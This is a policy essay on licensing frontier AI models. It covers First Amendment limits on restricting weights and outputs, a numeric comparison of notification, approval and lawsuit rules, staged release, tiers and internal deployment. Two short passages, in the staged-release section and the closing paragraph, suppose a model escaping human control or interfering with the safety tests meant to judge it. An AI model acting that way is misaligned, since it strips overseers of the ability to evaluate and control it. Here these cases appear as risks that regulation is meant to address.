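Courts have already considered whether requiring a license to publish software violates free speech. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle or a paper describing it, as Lawfare recounts. A federal district court held that source code, which people can read, is speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, partly because applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.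 The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and no higher court settled the question. The Commerce Department used the same export control system against Anthropic in June 2026.

Weights differ from Bernstein's code because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that the government can restrict them because of what they do.

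Whether a model's output is protected speech is more contested. Salib (2024) argues that it is not, because there is no protected speaker behind it, but accepts that weaker protection applies when the government regulates tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view and criticizes one of the first judges to face the question, who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". People use models to write political arguments, and a state that licensed models only if it approved of the opinions in their output would be censoring those people.

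Even if models receive protection, a license could still be constitutional. Mark and Scher explain that courts relax the Freedman safeguards for rules that don't depend on the content of speech. Security requirements for model weights would probably qualify. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon might not, because it examines content. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is among the most compelling interests, but a broad rule against "harmful" answers could easily fail. The page introducing an earlier version of this analysis, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as a starting point, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

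In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because such protections, including a published standard and access to a court, would also protect developers from political abuse. The drawback is that the government would lose some close cases that it would have won under a presumption of denial.

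### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is either 0.5% or 5%. Better models will replace it after two years. As in the earlier licensing example, releasing it for the full two years is worth +0.5 if the risk is 0.5% and −4 if the risk is 5%. Further tests will reveal the true risk after 90 days. Benefits and risks build up evenly over time. The government can stop a model that runs on the developer's computers but not one with published weights.

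Under the notification rule, the developer can release the model after 30 days unless the regulator shows that it is too dangerous. On day 30 the tests are still running, so the regulator cannot show this. Under the approval rule, the developer must wait for the results. If the government must sue, the developer releases the model at once, the government files its case on day 90, and the court takes another 90 days to decide.

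| Rule | Release | Value if risk is 0.5% | Value if risk is 5%, developer's computers | Value if risk is 5%, published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day notification | After day 30 | +0.48 | −0.33 | −3.83 |
| Approval | Day 90, if the risk is 0.5% | +0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Government must sue | Day 0 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

If a model stays on the developer's computers, notification is better than approval only if the regulator is more than about 89% sure that the risk is the lower figure. If the weights are published, the regulator has to be about 99% sure. The case for presuming denial is therefore much stronger for published weights.

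The example assumes that testing takes 90 days under every rule. In practice, a developer waiting for approval will hurry, while one already selling its model has a reason to delay the tests. The approval figure also assumes that officials decide on the day the results arrive. If they take another six months, the value of a model with the lower risk falls from 0.44 to 0.31.

Small changes to a rule can matter more than what the rule is called. If the developer had to show safety within the 30 days, as food packaging companies do, the regulator could object on day 30 because the evidence was inconclusive. The outcome would then be the same as under an approval rule, as long as the regulator remembered to object. An emergency court order on day 90 would halve the loss under the lawsuit rule, from 1.00 to 0.50. Under Freedman's procedure, the regulator could hold the model briefly and then ask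 a judge to extend the hold. That would work nearly as well as approval if judges accepted inconclusive tests as a reason to wait.

### Stages, tiers and expiry dates

A staged release gives a few users access first. If a tenth of the users had the model in the example between days 30 and 90, and harm rose in proportion to the number of users, the loss on the developer's computers would fall from 0.33 to 0.03. The assumption of proportional harm suits ordinary misuse, but not a model that escapes human control or a single skilled attacker who gets early access.

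Someone also has to choose the early users. When officials clear customers one by one, as with GPT-5.6, they have detailed control over who gets a commercial advantage. Published selection criteria would limit favoritism. Each stage should also end on a fixed date unless the regulator gives a reason to extend it. Otherwise, a temporary preview could last indefinitely. Publishing weights should be the last stage and require explicit approval, because it can't be undone.

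A licensing law with tiers can set a different default for each level of risk. Notification is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's computers and closely resembles one already in safe use. A model with a new and dangerous ability should need approval, with automatic release if the regulator misses a deadline. Publishing the weights of such a model should also need approval, but without automatic release. This strictest tier is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge, since publishing a file looks more like speech than selling access does. A court might require the government to sue promptly, so the law should include a quick procedure for doing so.

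The spending limit that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could determine which companies have to submit to tests, and the results could determine each company's tier. The government or an independent auditor should choose the most important tests, so that a developer cannot stay in a lower tier by skipping tests that might move it to a higher one.

A license that expires makes the developer justify its model again with evidence from actual use. But regulators find it hard to refuse renewal once customers depend on a product, as with dicamba. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that reveal their effects only after they begin and are hard to undo. They identify circumstances in which a regulator should commit not to review its decision again. Expiry suits frontier models that run on the developer's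 computers better than it suits most products, because customers can often move to a newer version, but it is almost useless for models whose weights have been published.

### Reasons and money

Officials should publish their reasons for each decision, including approvals. They can leave out details that would help attackers and still name the standard, the main evidence and any conditions. Developers would learn what counts as proof, and outsiders could see whether officials treated similar companies alike.

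The terms of a license should be public, so that nobody has to sue to learn them. The White House has not published the framework for the current American review, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to enforce a request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

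A regulator also needs enough staff to test models by its deadlines, and developers can afford to fund that staff. A permanent annual charge based on a developer's size would give companies less leverage than the FDA's user fees do. If money still runs short, one advantage of a presumption of denial is that developers will complain loudly about delays, whereas under notification the public may never notice that a review did not happen.

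### New versions and internal deployment

A license that covered only the exact weights the regulator tested would require a new application for every small correction, while one that covered every later version would let a developer change the model greatly under the same license. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report on new abilities at regular intervals, and also before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. This avoids the need to define a "new model", though regulators and developers would still argue about what counts as large. Comparing each version with the last one that went through a full assessment would stop small changes from accumulating unnoticed, as they did with hip implants.

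A license that applies only at release does not cover dangers from models still inside the company. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unapproved drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of theft or misuse, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model. A developer can also use the model before release, for example to trade on financial markets or to write the next model's code. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that two models that are safe separately might be dangerous together.

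Requiring permission for every internal experiment would stop much of the research that makes models safer and would overwhelm any regulator. For most work, it would be enough to require developers to report large training runs, follow security rules and allow outside inspection. Requiring permission makes more sense before a model gets broad control over its developer's research or security systems, because a faulty model could then interfere with the tests that a later decision about release would depend on.
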